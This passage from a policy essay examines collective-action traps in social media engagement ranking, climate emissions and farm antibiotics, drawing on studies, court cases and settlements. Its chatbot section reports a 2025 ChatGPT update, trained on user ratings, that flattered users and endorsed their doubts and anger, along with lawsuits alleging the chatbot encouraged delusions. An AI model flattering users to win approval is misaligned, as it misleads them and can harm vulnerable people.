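In a project called Mercury, which began in 2020, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen had people stop using Facebook for a week. Those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others, according to a court filing that Horwitz described for Reuters in November 2025. Meta ended the project, and one employee compared staying silent about the results to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed, since people who expected to feel better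 without Facebook did feel better.

Some of the records show managers weighing teenagers' safety against growth. In 2019 Instagram suspended filters that imitate cosmetic surgery after outside experts warned about them. Zuckerberg allowed them again in 2020, writing that there was clear demand and that he had seen no data showing harm. Staff had also considered making teenagers' accounts private by default, so that strangers could not easily contact them. According to the plaintiffs' brief, the growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million teenage users a year if it did this. Instagram made the change for new users under 16 in 2021 and for all users under 16 in 2024.

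These documents, like the bankers' emails about worthless mortgage securities, come from lawyers who were looking for damaging ones. They still show that senior people knew of specific risks and what their companies would lose by reducing them.

### Rivals and short video

TikTok launched in the United States in its present form in August 2018. It filled the screen with short videos, mostly from strangers, and quickly adjusted its selection based on how long each person watched. Instagram introduced its own version, Reels, in August 2020. The messaging app Snapchat followed with Spotlight that November, and Google's YouTube brought Shorts to the United States in March 2021.

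Meta lost money at first by copying TikTok with Reels, because an hour spent on Reels brought in less advertising revenue than an hour spent on Meta's older formats. But in February 2022 Meta reported Facebook's first quarterly drop in daily users. Zuckerberg named TikTok as a competitor for people's time, and Meta's shares fell 26% in a day.

Users switch to other platforms when one becomes less absorbing. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give some consenting users a newest-first feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and those on Instagram spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg relied on other evidence of switching when he ruled that Meta did not hold an illegal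 monopoly.

A platform that gave up engagement ranking while its rivals kept it would therefore lose business to them. This explains the rush into short video well, but Facebook's earlier decisions less well. Facebook changed its ranking seven months before TikTok's American launch. In 2021 about 40% of Meta's revenue was operating profit, and Zuckerberg held most of the shareholder votes, so investors could not remove him as they could a bank's chief executive. By Shleifer's reasoning, such a company can afford scruples. Competition made restraint expensive for Meta, but the company could have paid for much of it and chose not to.

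### A trap among users

Users can also keep one another on a platform, whatever the companies do. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured this in an experiment with more than 1,000 US college students, reported in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked the students about TikTok, Instagram and, for comparison, map apps.

They valued each platform in three steps. First, they asked how much money a student would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. Then they asked the same question but told the student to assume that all participating students at the university had also received an offer to deactivate. Finally, they asked whether the student would want every participant's account deactivated, including their own, and how much the student would pay for this or need to be paid to accept it.

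The students had a reason to answer truthfully. In the first step, for example, the researchers would select a student at random, draw a random sum and offer it only if the student's answers showed that it was enough. A student who overstated the amount they would accept could not raise the payment but could miss an offer they would have taken.

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment asked to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
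| Average payment asked if the others also had an offer to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average payment offered for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |
| Share who would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave while others stayed but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. If both figures are right, being the only one without TikTok felt $79 worse than being on a campus where nobody had it. Among non-users in the study, 83% would have paid to shut down TikTok and 56% to shut down Instagram, which implies that each user makes things worse for people who stay away. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later policy brief by the same researchers, reports that the average offer rose to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram when non-users were included.

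Users who wanted a platform gone most often gave fear of missing out as their reason for still using it. Only 5% of the students would have preferred a world without map apps, so they did not dislike phone apps in general.

The evidence is weaker for Instagram, because fewer than half of its users would have paid for a shutdown. Even for TikTok, only a third of users said they would prefer a world without it, although 60% would have paid for a four-week shutdown on campus. The sample was also selective, since only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, according to a 2024 version of the paper. The campus-wide shutdown never happened, because it required two-thirds of a university's students to join. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of reaching that number at about 45% on average.

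This trap resembles a prisoner's dilemma among users rather than companies, and it could arise even if a platform had no competitors. Breaking up Meta would not free a student whose friends were all on Instagram. Neither would a truce between Meta and TikTok, unless it changed how much time those friends spent there. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies gain by making it more unpleasant to stay off their platforms, for example by reminding non-users of what they are missing.

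### How large is the harm?

In experiments, people who leave a platform benefit slightly on average. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US elections. Those who left gained about an hour a day, knew less about the news and held less polarized views on policy. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 of a standard deviation. In a later experiment with about 35,000 people, six weeks away improved emotional state by 0.06 of a standard deviation for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users.

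Changing the feed without removing it has had mixed results. Guess and colleagues found that the users who saw the newest posts first in 2020 did not become measurably less polarized. Meta cited this and related studies as evidence that its ranking does not cause harmful polarization. But Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, so the ranked feed contained less of it than usual. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 users of X (formerly Twitter). After ten days, users' feelings toward the opposing party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale.

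Researchers disagree most about social media's effects on teenagers. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. In May 2023 the US surgeon general, Vivek Murthy, warned that nobody could yet conclude that social media was safe enough for children. Seven months later, a US National Academies committee found that the evidence did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population. Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (2026) notes evidence that young people who use social media in moderation report higher well-being than those who do not use it.

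A small average effect can include severe harm to a minority, which is what most of the lawsuits allege. Experiments that take one person at a time off social media also miss any harm that depends on everyone using it, and the person who leaves may suffer from being left out. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) avoided this problem by comparing US colleges that gained access to Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. When Facebook reached a whole campus, students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations. That effect is still small, and Facebook had no ranked feed in 2004, so the study measures the effect of social media's arrival rather than of engagement optimization.

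Honest scientific doubt can therefore explain some of the delay in acting on teenagers' mental health, but not Facebook's delay over the angry-face reaction, because the company's own data scientists agreed on the setting's effects.

### Verdicts, settlements and age limits

U.S. courts began to force changes in 2026. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). She had argued that she was harmed by features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and both companies appealed.

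The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people, but they have settled several of the cases chosen to test the claims of thousands of other plaintiffs. All four defendants, Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, settled with a Kentucky school district before its trial. They also settled with two teenagers whose case reached court in October. Snap was the last to settle, on November 2 (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026).

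The largest agreement came on August 26, eight days into four states' trial against Meta. It covers nearly every state, though it still needed a court's approval when the states announced it. Meta agreed to pay at least $12 billion and admitted no wrongdoing. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must hide the number of likes from them and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, a type Zuckerberg had allowed again in 2020.

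Some terms of Meta's settlement depend on its rivals. If other platforms accept similar rules, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta would then also pay about $5 billion more, provided that TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on comparable payments. Meta explained in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app "simply move to another".

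This is the kind of conditional commitment that Schelling thought could solve such problems, and the evidence that users switch apps supports Meta's explanation. But Meta proposed it only once a jury was hearing the case, and the arrangement also benefits Meta by burdening its competitors. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, likens the extra payment to a bounty for imposing rules on a company's competitors and says she has found no precedent for it. A month later TikTok settled with Alabama on similar terms, agreeing to pay $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other states also settle with it.

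The Meta settlement leaves infinite scroll in place, and teenagers get a feed without personalized ranking only if they choose it. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that most of the terms repeat what some states already require or what Meta says it already offers. The settlement still matters because it makes those features enforceable, so Meta can no longer drop them when engagement falls.

Australia has gone further by requiring ten large platforms, since December 10, 2025, to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, with fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. A rule like this addresses both traps because it binds rival companies all at once and takes a child's friends off the platforms along with the child. But it works only as well as the age checks, and children have found ways around them. The United Nations human rights office has warned that blocking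 children is not an effective long-term answer, according to *Meta TikTok and YouTube to pay millions after Kentucky school district's explosive lawsuit*. Its head, Volker Türk, blames design choices such as infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications.

The European Union has used its Digital Services Act to act against the designs themselves. The act requires large platforms to reduce risks to users and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue. In 2024 TikTok withdrew a scheme in Europe that rewarded people for watching videos, after the European Commission opened an investigation. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations broke the law, and said TikTok might have to change the basic design of its service. TikTok called the finding false.

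### Whether chatbots repeat the pattern

Developers can train chatbots on users' reactions, much as social media companies use reactions to rank posts. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, whereas Facebook took about three years to stop rewarding posts for angry reactions.

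*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, New York Times, 2025) reported that the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. He said that a safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, and he set a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year, although OpenAI has said that it does not measure success by time spent. Also that month, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The figure does not show whether ChatGPT made any of them worse.

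How a chatbot company earns its money affects how much it gains from longer conversations. Each message from a subscriber on a fixed monthly fee uses more computing power, while a user who sees advertisements can bring in more revenue by staying. *AI and the Evolution of Social Media* (Schneier and Sanders, 2024) predicted that AI companies would come under pressure to put advertisements into conversations. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) points out that OpenAI now shows advertisements to some ChatGPT users, and that people tell chatbots directly what social media companies have to infer from behavior, including medical problems and secrets.

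The trap among users is weaker for chatbots, because someone who gives up ChatGPT does not lose touch with friends who still use it. But people may stay for other reasons. Schneier and Sanders expect that an assistant that knows a person's life will be hard to replace, especially for people who treat it as a friend or therapist.

US states have moved against OpenAI sooner than they did against social media companies. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on October 14 (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. If the states prove this, they will still have to show whether the failures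 came from a pursuit of engagement or from a technology that OpenAI could not fully control. OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies, which would also bind its competitors.

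## Greenhouse gas emissions

In November 1965, scientists advising President Lyndon Johnson reported that burning coal, oil and gas was adding carbon dioxide to the air, where it traps heat. They expected the atmosphere to contain about 25% more of the gas by 2000 and thought this could cause marked changes in climate, "not controllable through local or even national efforts". The only remedy they discussed was spreading reflective particles over the oceans, and they did not suggest burning less fuel.

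### What governments and oil companies knew

In 1979 the White House asked the US National Academy of Sciences to check forecasts of global warming. A group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5–4.5°C, most likely by about 3°C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for governments, also gave 3°C as its best estimate, with a narrower range.

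In June 1992 more than 150 countries signed the United Nations (UN) climate convention in Rio de Janeiro. They agreed to hold greenhouse gases below a dangerous level, and the richer countries accepted a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The US Senate approved the treaty that October. By then at the latest, the governments of nearly all the large emitters had recognized the harm.

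*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) cites documents showing that the largest US oil and gas trade association knew by the 1950s that its products could warm the planet, the coal industry by the 1960s, and Exxon by the late 1970s. One Exxon memo contained a warning of "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". The paper also compares the temperature projections that the company's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, the scientists projected about 0.2°C of warming per decade. A conference abstract of the same title (Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes, 2023) concludes that these projections were at least as skillful as those of academic and government scientists.

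In public, however, the company's leaders said something different. Lee Raymond, Exxon's chief executive, told an oil congress in Beijing in October 1997 that the earth was cooler than it had been 20 years before. Supran accused the company of exaggerating uncertainties and feigning ignorance, according to *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), a press release from the German climate institute PIK. ExxonMobil has long denied misleading anyone. Many of its scientists' projections appeared in journals that governments could read, so Exxon's knowledge cannot explain why governments waited, though its public campaigning may partly explain it.

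Experts disagreed about how fast to cut emissions. In the early 1990s the economist William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate, recommended starting with a small carbon tax and raising it slowly. That disagreement could justify caution about deep cuts, but most governments did not adopt even a small tax.

### Emissions since 1990

Emissions kept rising after each of these warnings. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein et al., 2026) gives emissions from fossil fuels and cement as amounts of carbon, which are converted to carbon dioxide below.

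| Year | Event | Billion tonnes of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Report to President Johnson | 11.3 |
| 1979 | Charney report | 19.5 |
| 1990 | Baseline for the first targets | 22.7 |
| 1992 | UN climate convention | 22.5 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | 24.4 |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | 35.4 |
| 2024 | | 38.6 |

Emissions in 2024 were 70% higher than in 1990. By the same data, 54% of the fossil carbon dioxide emitted since 1850 was released after countries signed the convention. The world's population grew by about half between 1990 and 2024, while emissions per person rose by 11% and have fallen slowly since 2012.

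Growth in annual emissions slowed from 31% between 2000 and 2010 to 9% between 2014 and 2024. The newest edition of the budget, which also subtracts the carbon dioxide that cement slowly reabsorbs, projects a fall of 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* attributes the fall to solar and wind power and to the conflict in Iran, which cut oil use. The fall may not be the start of a lasting decline. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, and total emissions should still reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes because of fires and forest loss in Southeast Asia.

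The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares governments' plans with their goals each year in its Emissions Gap Report. In the Paris Agreement, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Current policies would lead to about 2.8°C by 2100, and the latest pledges, if fully kept, would lead to 2.6°C (Al-Monitor, *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action*, 2026). UNEP now considers passing 1.5°C unavoidable. To return below that level by 2100, the world would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035. The pledges add up to a cut of 11–15% (Carbon Brief, *UNEP*, 2026).

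### Why a country gains little by cutting alone

Suppose ten equal countries share the damage from warming equally, and each tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage, close to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 2023 estimate of $190. Only $20 of this falls on the country that emits the tonne. A country that considers only itself will make the cuts that cost less than $20 a tonne and skip the rest, although all ten would gain if everyone made every cut costing less than $200. A country that benefits from others' cuts while making few of its own is free-riding. Even a complete free-rider would make the cheapest cuts, so free-riding alone cannot explain why a country subsidizes coal.

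International trade raises the cost of going first. Suppose a European cement maker emits 0.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide for every tonne of cement and pays €75 for each tonne emitted. This adds €45 to a product that may sell for about €100. A foreign competitor that pays nothing can undercut it, and if production then moves abroad, the emissions move too. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it as a rate:

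leakage rate = increase in emissions abroad ÷ cut in emissions at home

Leakage also occurs through fuel prices, even if no factory moves. When one group of countries burns less oil, the world price falls a little and other countries burn more.

Most estimates of leakage come from models of the world economy. The economists Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion combined 25 such studies in 2014 and found leakage rates that mostly lay between 5% and 25%, with an average of 14%. At the average rate, a group of countries that cuts its emissions by 100 million tonnes still lowers world emissions by 86 million tonnes. Some models give much higher rates for cement and steel, whose emissions are expensive to cut.

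Studies of what companies actually did have mostly found less leakage. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan (2019) examined trade in European manufactured goods and found no evidence that the European Union's (EU) carbon price had caused leakage. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) got similar results when they checked whether multinational companies had shifted emissions out of Europe between 2007 and 2014. But the carbon price was low for most of that time, and the EU gave heavy industry most of its permits free because it feared leakage, so these studies cannot show what a high price without free permits would do. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2015) did find an effect across a wider group of countries. When a country took on a target under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialized countries, the carbon emitted in making its imports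 from countries without targets rose by about 8%.

Leakage therefore offsets only part of the benefit of acting alone. It matters more politically than it does for total emissions, because a few industries and towns bear most of the loss.

### The Senate's 95–0 vote

On July 25, 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. It advised the president not to sign any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions unless developing countries accepted limits in the same period. The senators also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the US economy, and named job losses and "trade disadvantages" among the dangers.

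The Kyoto Protocol set no limits for China or India. Their governments argued that rich countries had caused most of the problem and had agreed in 1992 to take the lead. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001 because it exempted 80% of the world and would, he said, harm the US economy.

The senators had some reason to worry. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter within a decade and now produces 32% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide. But the argument also suited people who wanted no climate policy. Byrd represented West Virginia, a coal state. In 1997 industry groups paid for advertisements arguing that the planned treaty was not global and would not work. In 1995, scientists advising the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby of oil, coal and car companies, had written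 in an internal draft that the human influence on climate "cannot be denied".

Later events provide a rough test of the argument. In 2014 China promised for the first time that its emissions would stop growing, by about 2030, and in Paris a year later nearly every country brought its own target. If the senators had objected mainly because other countries were doing nothing, opposition in Washington should have softened. But in June 2017 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. He complained, correctly, that China could go on increasing its emissions for years, so the test is not decisive.

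### Free-riding or domestic conflict

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued against the competitive explanation in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020). They reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with policymakers, and concluded that the evidence for free-riding was weak compared with the theory's influence. They argue that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, and whether or not a treaty restrains free-riders. In their account, policy depends on conflict within each country between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose, such as coal mine owners and workers.

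They reasoned that if fear of free-riding governed climate policy, countries would act or retreat as others did, and would do little until a treaty protected them from free-riders.

Some countries have acted on emissions without waiting for others to do the same. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Norway and Sweden followed in 1991, before any climate treaty existed. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the EU and Japan still ratified it, and the EU opened its carbon market in 2005 without an American counterpart. Policies have often changed when a government changed. Australia refused to ratify Kyoto under John Howard and ratified it under Kevin Rudd in 2007. It began charging for carbon emissions in 2012 and stopped in 2014, after Tony Abbott won an election promising to "axe the tax". Nothing other countries did in those two years explains the reversal.

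Aklin and Mildenberger also argued that many events offered as proof of free-riding fit their own theory just as well. For example, a senator afraid of Chinese competition and a senator protecting coal miners would both have voted for the Byrd-Hagel resolution.

The published reply attacks the test rather than the history. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, point out that standard models of collective action predict neither matching nor inaction, so finding neither tells us nothing about whether countries free-ride. A simple version of such a model shows why. Let b be what a country gains from each tonne that anyone cuts, and let cutting a tonnes cost the country ca²/2. The last tonne it cuts then costs ca. The country therefore keeps cutting until ca equals b, which gives

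a = b/c

Other countries' cuts do not appear in this formula. A country makes some cuts even without a treaty, and it makes the same cuts if a neighbor gives up. If N identical countries could bind one another, each would cut Nb/c, which is N times as much. With ten countries, free-riding would mean that each makes a tenth of the cuts that would be best for them all. In other versions of the model, a country cuts less when others cut more, because the remaining warming is less damaging, which is the opposite of matching their cuts. By this reasoning, the EU's decision to carry on after the American exit was not evidence against free-riding.

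Aklin and Mildenberger replied in the same issue with *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). They had a point, because if a theory is compatible with both action and inaction, its supporters still need to find something it explains better than domestic politics does.

The size of each country's effort might test the model, which predicts that small countries will do almost nothing. Sweden has less than 1% of the world economy. If damage is proportional to income, Sweden gains at most $2 from cutting a tonne, yet its carbon tax has passed $100 a tonne. Narrow national self-interest cannot explain the tax, but some of its details do reflect concern about competition. For more than two decades Sweden taxed manufacturers at a much lower rate than households, and it ended the discount for companies outside the EU's carbon market only in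 2018.

Some governments have also made their efforts depend on what other countries do. Before the Copenhagen summit of 2009, the EU promised to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It judged that they had not and kept the target at 20%. When Canada abandoned the Kyoto Protocol in 2011, its environment minister said the treaty could not work without the United States and China. But Canada was also far from meeting its target, and its government supported a growing oil industry.

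Domestic politics thus seems to explain better whether a country has a climate policy, while foreign competition helps explain how far the policy goes and which industries it spares. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, links the two accounts. Fossil fuel producers bear concentrated costs from climate action, so they lobby their governments against it or pass the costs on to consumers. When this happens in many countries at once, it looks like states are failing to cooperate. A working paper co-written by the political scientist Helen Milner finds both theories incomplete because they leave out how unequally warming will affect countries, companies and people.

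The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If free-riding is the main obstacle, governments need a treaty with conditions and penalties. If the main obstacle is domestic groups that would lose from climate policy, governments need to compensate or outvote them, and a treaty helps mainly by strengthening the groups that would gain. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten large emitting countries on how the public reacts to foreign pledges. Only unconditional pledges increased support for climate action among people in other countries. This counts against using conditional offers to win over foreign voters, though governments negotiating in private may respond to them differently.

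### Cheaper solar power and the EU's carbon price

Falling prices for solar panels and batteries have done more than any treaty to reduce what a country loses by cutting its emissions. In 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years, and German consumers paid for it through their bills. Demand grew, manufacturers in China built ever larger factories, and competition between them drove prices down. Researchers have found that each doubling of the number of panels ever made lowers their price by about 20%. At that rate, ten doublings, which multiply the total by roughly a thousand, cut the price by about 89%. Battery packs for electric cars also cost about 90% less in 2024 than in 2010.

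Germany paid heavily for a benefit that went mostly to people in other countries, which a free-rider would not have done. Once solar power was cheap, a government could choose it to save money, whatever it thought of climate change. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts since the Paris Agreement, according to the summary of UNEP's 2026 report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add, and half of the avoided emissions are in China. According to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), 40 economies significantly reduced their fossil emissions between 2016 and 2025 while growing, compared with 22 in the decade before, but those 40 produce only 26% of the world's fossil emissions.

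Cheap solar panels do little to cut emissions from making cement, steel or fertilizer, so the EU relies on a carbon price there. Its carbon market limits the total emissions of power stations, factories and airlines. Each company must hand in a permit for every tonne it emits, and companies that cut emissions cheaply can sell their spare permits. The limit was so loose at first that a permit cost less than €10 for most of the years from 2012 to 2017. Even so, Patrick Bayer and Aklin estimated in 2020 that the market had prevented more than a billion tonnes of emissions between 2008 and 2016. After the EU tightened the limit, the price reached €100 in February 2023. By 2024, emissions from the power stations and factories in the scheme were about half their 2005 level, though cheaper renewable power accounts for part of the fall.

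The EU addresses leakage with the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a charge on imported steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity. It has applied since January 2026, after a trial period in which importers only reported emissions. Suppose making a tonne of imported steel emitted two tonnes of carbon dioxide, the EU carbon price is €75 a tonne, and the steelmaker has already paid €10 a tonne at home. Once the charge applies in full, the importer will owe 2 × (75 − 10) = €130. The EU is phasing in the charge as it withdraws its own producers' free permits, 2.5% of them in 2026 and all of them by 2034.

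The deduction for carbon prices paid elsewhere gives exporting countries a reason to set their own, since they then keep revenue that would otherwise go to the EU. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, passed a law in July 2025 to create a carbon market. China extended its market to steel, cement and aluminum the same year, although it had planned wider coverage long before the EU adopted the charge. In the models that Branger and Quirion reviewed, border charges lowered average leakage from 14% to 6%.

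Some leakage would remain, because the charge doesn't stop oil from getting cheaper on the world market or protect European exporters from untaxed rivals abroad. A foreign steelmaker can also send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. India and China have criticized the charge as protectionist, and Russia has challenged it at the World Trade Organization.

In November 2025, EU governments agreed to delay a planned carbon price on heating and road fuel from 2027 to 2028, because several of them feared how households would react to higher bills. This was the EU's most visible recent retreat on emissions, and it had little to do with foreign rivals.

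### Net-zero pledges and US withdrawals

According to the energy news service Argus, about 106 countries, with 72% of the world's emissions, now have net-zero targets, meaning they aim to remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they still emit. Many companies have set such targets too, usually voluntarily.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance tested whether competitors could restrain themselves together. Banks founded it in April 2021 with UN support, and it grew to more than 140 members, who promised to bring the emissions of the companies they finance to net zero by 2050. In a 2024 paper, Parinitha Sastry and two colleagues found that members had not reduced their lending to polluting companies any more than other banks had. Mongabay's *Record fossil fuel emissions in 2025 despite renewables buildout, report says* (2025) notes that banks' financing of fossil fuels rose by more than 20%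 in 2024, when nearly all the alliance's members were still in it.

The six largest US banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance between December 2024 and January 2025. Republican officials had accused financial companies of conspiring against fossil fuels, and Texas had barred banks it considered hostile to the oil industry from some state business. A bank that stayed risked losing customers, the danger Charles Prince had cited at Citigroup, and facing an antitrust case. Large Canadian, Japanese and British banks soon followed the Americans. In April 2025 the remaining members dropped the requirement to align their lending with limiting warming to 1.5°C, and that October the alliance closed. Political pressure did more to break it up than rivals taking its members' business, but the departures show how little kept members from leaving.

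Governments can leave their agreements too. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement for a second time, and the exit took effect a year later. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* estimated that the exit would cancel about 0.1°C of the reduction in projected warming. In January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would also leave the 1992 UN climate convention. The following month the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the legal basis for limiting emissions from cars.

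The EPA argued, among other things, that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would make no material difference to the global climate. Any country could say this about any one of its industries, and the scientists of 1965 had already written that national efforts could not control the problem. But no other country followed when the United States first left the Paris Agreement in 2020. This supports Aklin and Mildenberger's claim that governments do not simply copy one another's retreats, although Kennard and Schnakenberg would point out that a free-riding country has no need to leave a treaty that carries no penalties.

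The companies building AI also have voluntary climate pledges, but their emissions have risen as they build data centers. Google aims to halve its emissions from their 2019 level by 2030, but in 2024 they were 51% above that level. Microsoft promised in 2020 to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, but by its 2024 financial year its emissions had grown by 23%. Amazon, which aims for net zero by 2040, reported a 6% increase in 2024. Much of the growth comes from making the steel, concrete and chips for new data centers, and running the data centers on clean electricity does not reduce those emissions. Buying clean power has helped reduce emissions from energy use, which fell by 12% at Google's data centers in 2024 even though they used 27% more electricity than in 2023. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Bloomberg in 2024 that AI had put the company's goal about five times as far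 away as it was in 2020, but Microsoft kept the goal and continued building data centers.

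## Antibiotics in farm animals

Removing antibiotics from animal feed costs far less than giving up fossil fuels, but it also took decades. A British government committee warned in 1969 that feeding farm animals low doses of these drugs bred resistant bacteria. In 2006, the EU ended the use of antibiotics to make animals grow faster. The United States did so in 2017 for drugs that matter in human medicine, but its farmers may still give those drugs to healthy animals to prevent disease.

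### How low doses breed resistance

Antibiotics kill bacteria or slow their growth. In a large population, a few bacteria usually carry a gene that protects them, and these multiply faster than the rest while the drug is present. Suppose one in a million bacteria in a pig's gut is resistant, and with a low dose of antibiotic in the feed, resistant bacteria divide one more time each day than the others. The ratio of resistant to ordinary bacteria then doubles daily, so after 20 days it has grown about a millionfold and about half of the bacteria are resistant.

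A low dose of antibiotics in feed can continue for weeks in every animal in a barn, and partly resistant bacteria can survive it and become more resistant. A short course at full strength also favors resistant bacteria, but it ends within days and usually reaches fewer animals.

Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to other species of bacteria, often several genes at a time. A drug that only animals receive can therefore make human medicines less effective. *Regulation of Antibiotic Use in Livestock* gives the example of avoparcin, a growth promoter related to the hospital drug vancomycin. Using it in poultry led to gut bacteria that vancomycin could not kill.

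*Economics of Antibiotic Use in U.S. Livestock Production* (Sneeringer, MacDonald and colleagues, 2015), a report for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), describes three ways resistant bacteria reach people: they handle or eat contaminated meat, touch live animals or manure, or catch the bacteria from someone already infected. Farm Forward, a group that campaigns against factory farming, reports in its fact sheet *The Most Medicated Bird on the Table* (2026) that a resistant strain of salmonella from raw turkey sickened 358 Americans between 2017 and 2019 and put 133 of them in the hospital.

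Farmers give animals antibiotics to treat disease, prevent it, and promote growth. Treatment can mean dosing the whole barn once some animals fall ill. Prevention means dosing healthy animals when crowding or early weaning makes an outbreak likely. Antibiotics can also make healthy animals gain weight faster or on less feed, probably because the drugs suppress gut bacteria that compete with the animals for nutrients. The same drug at a similar dose can both prevent disease and promote growth, so a farmer can sometimes respond to a ban on growth promotion by changing only the stated purpose.

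### From the Swann report to the bans

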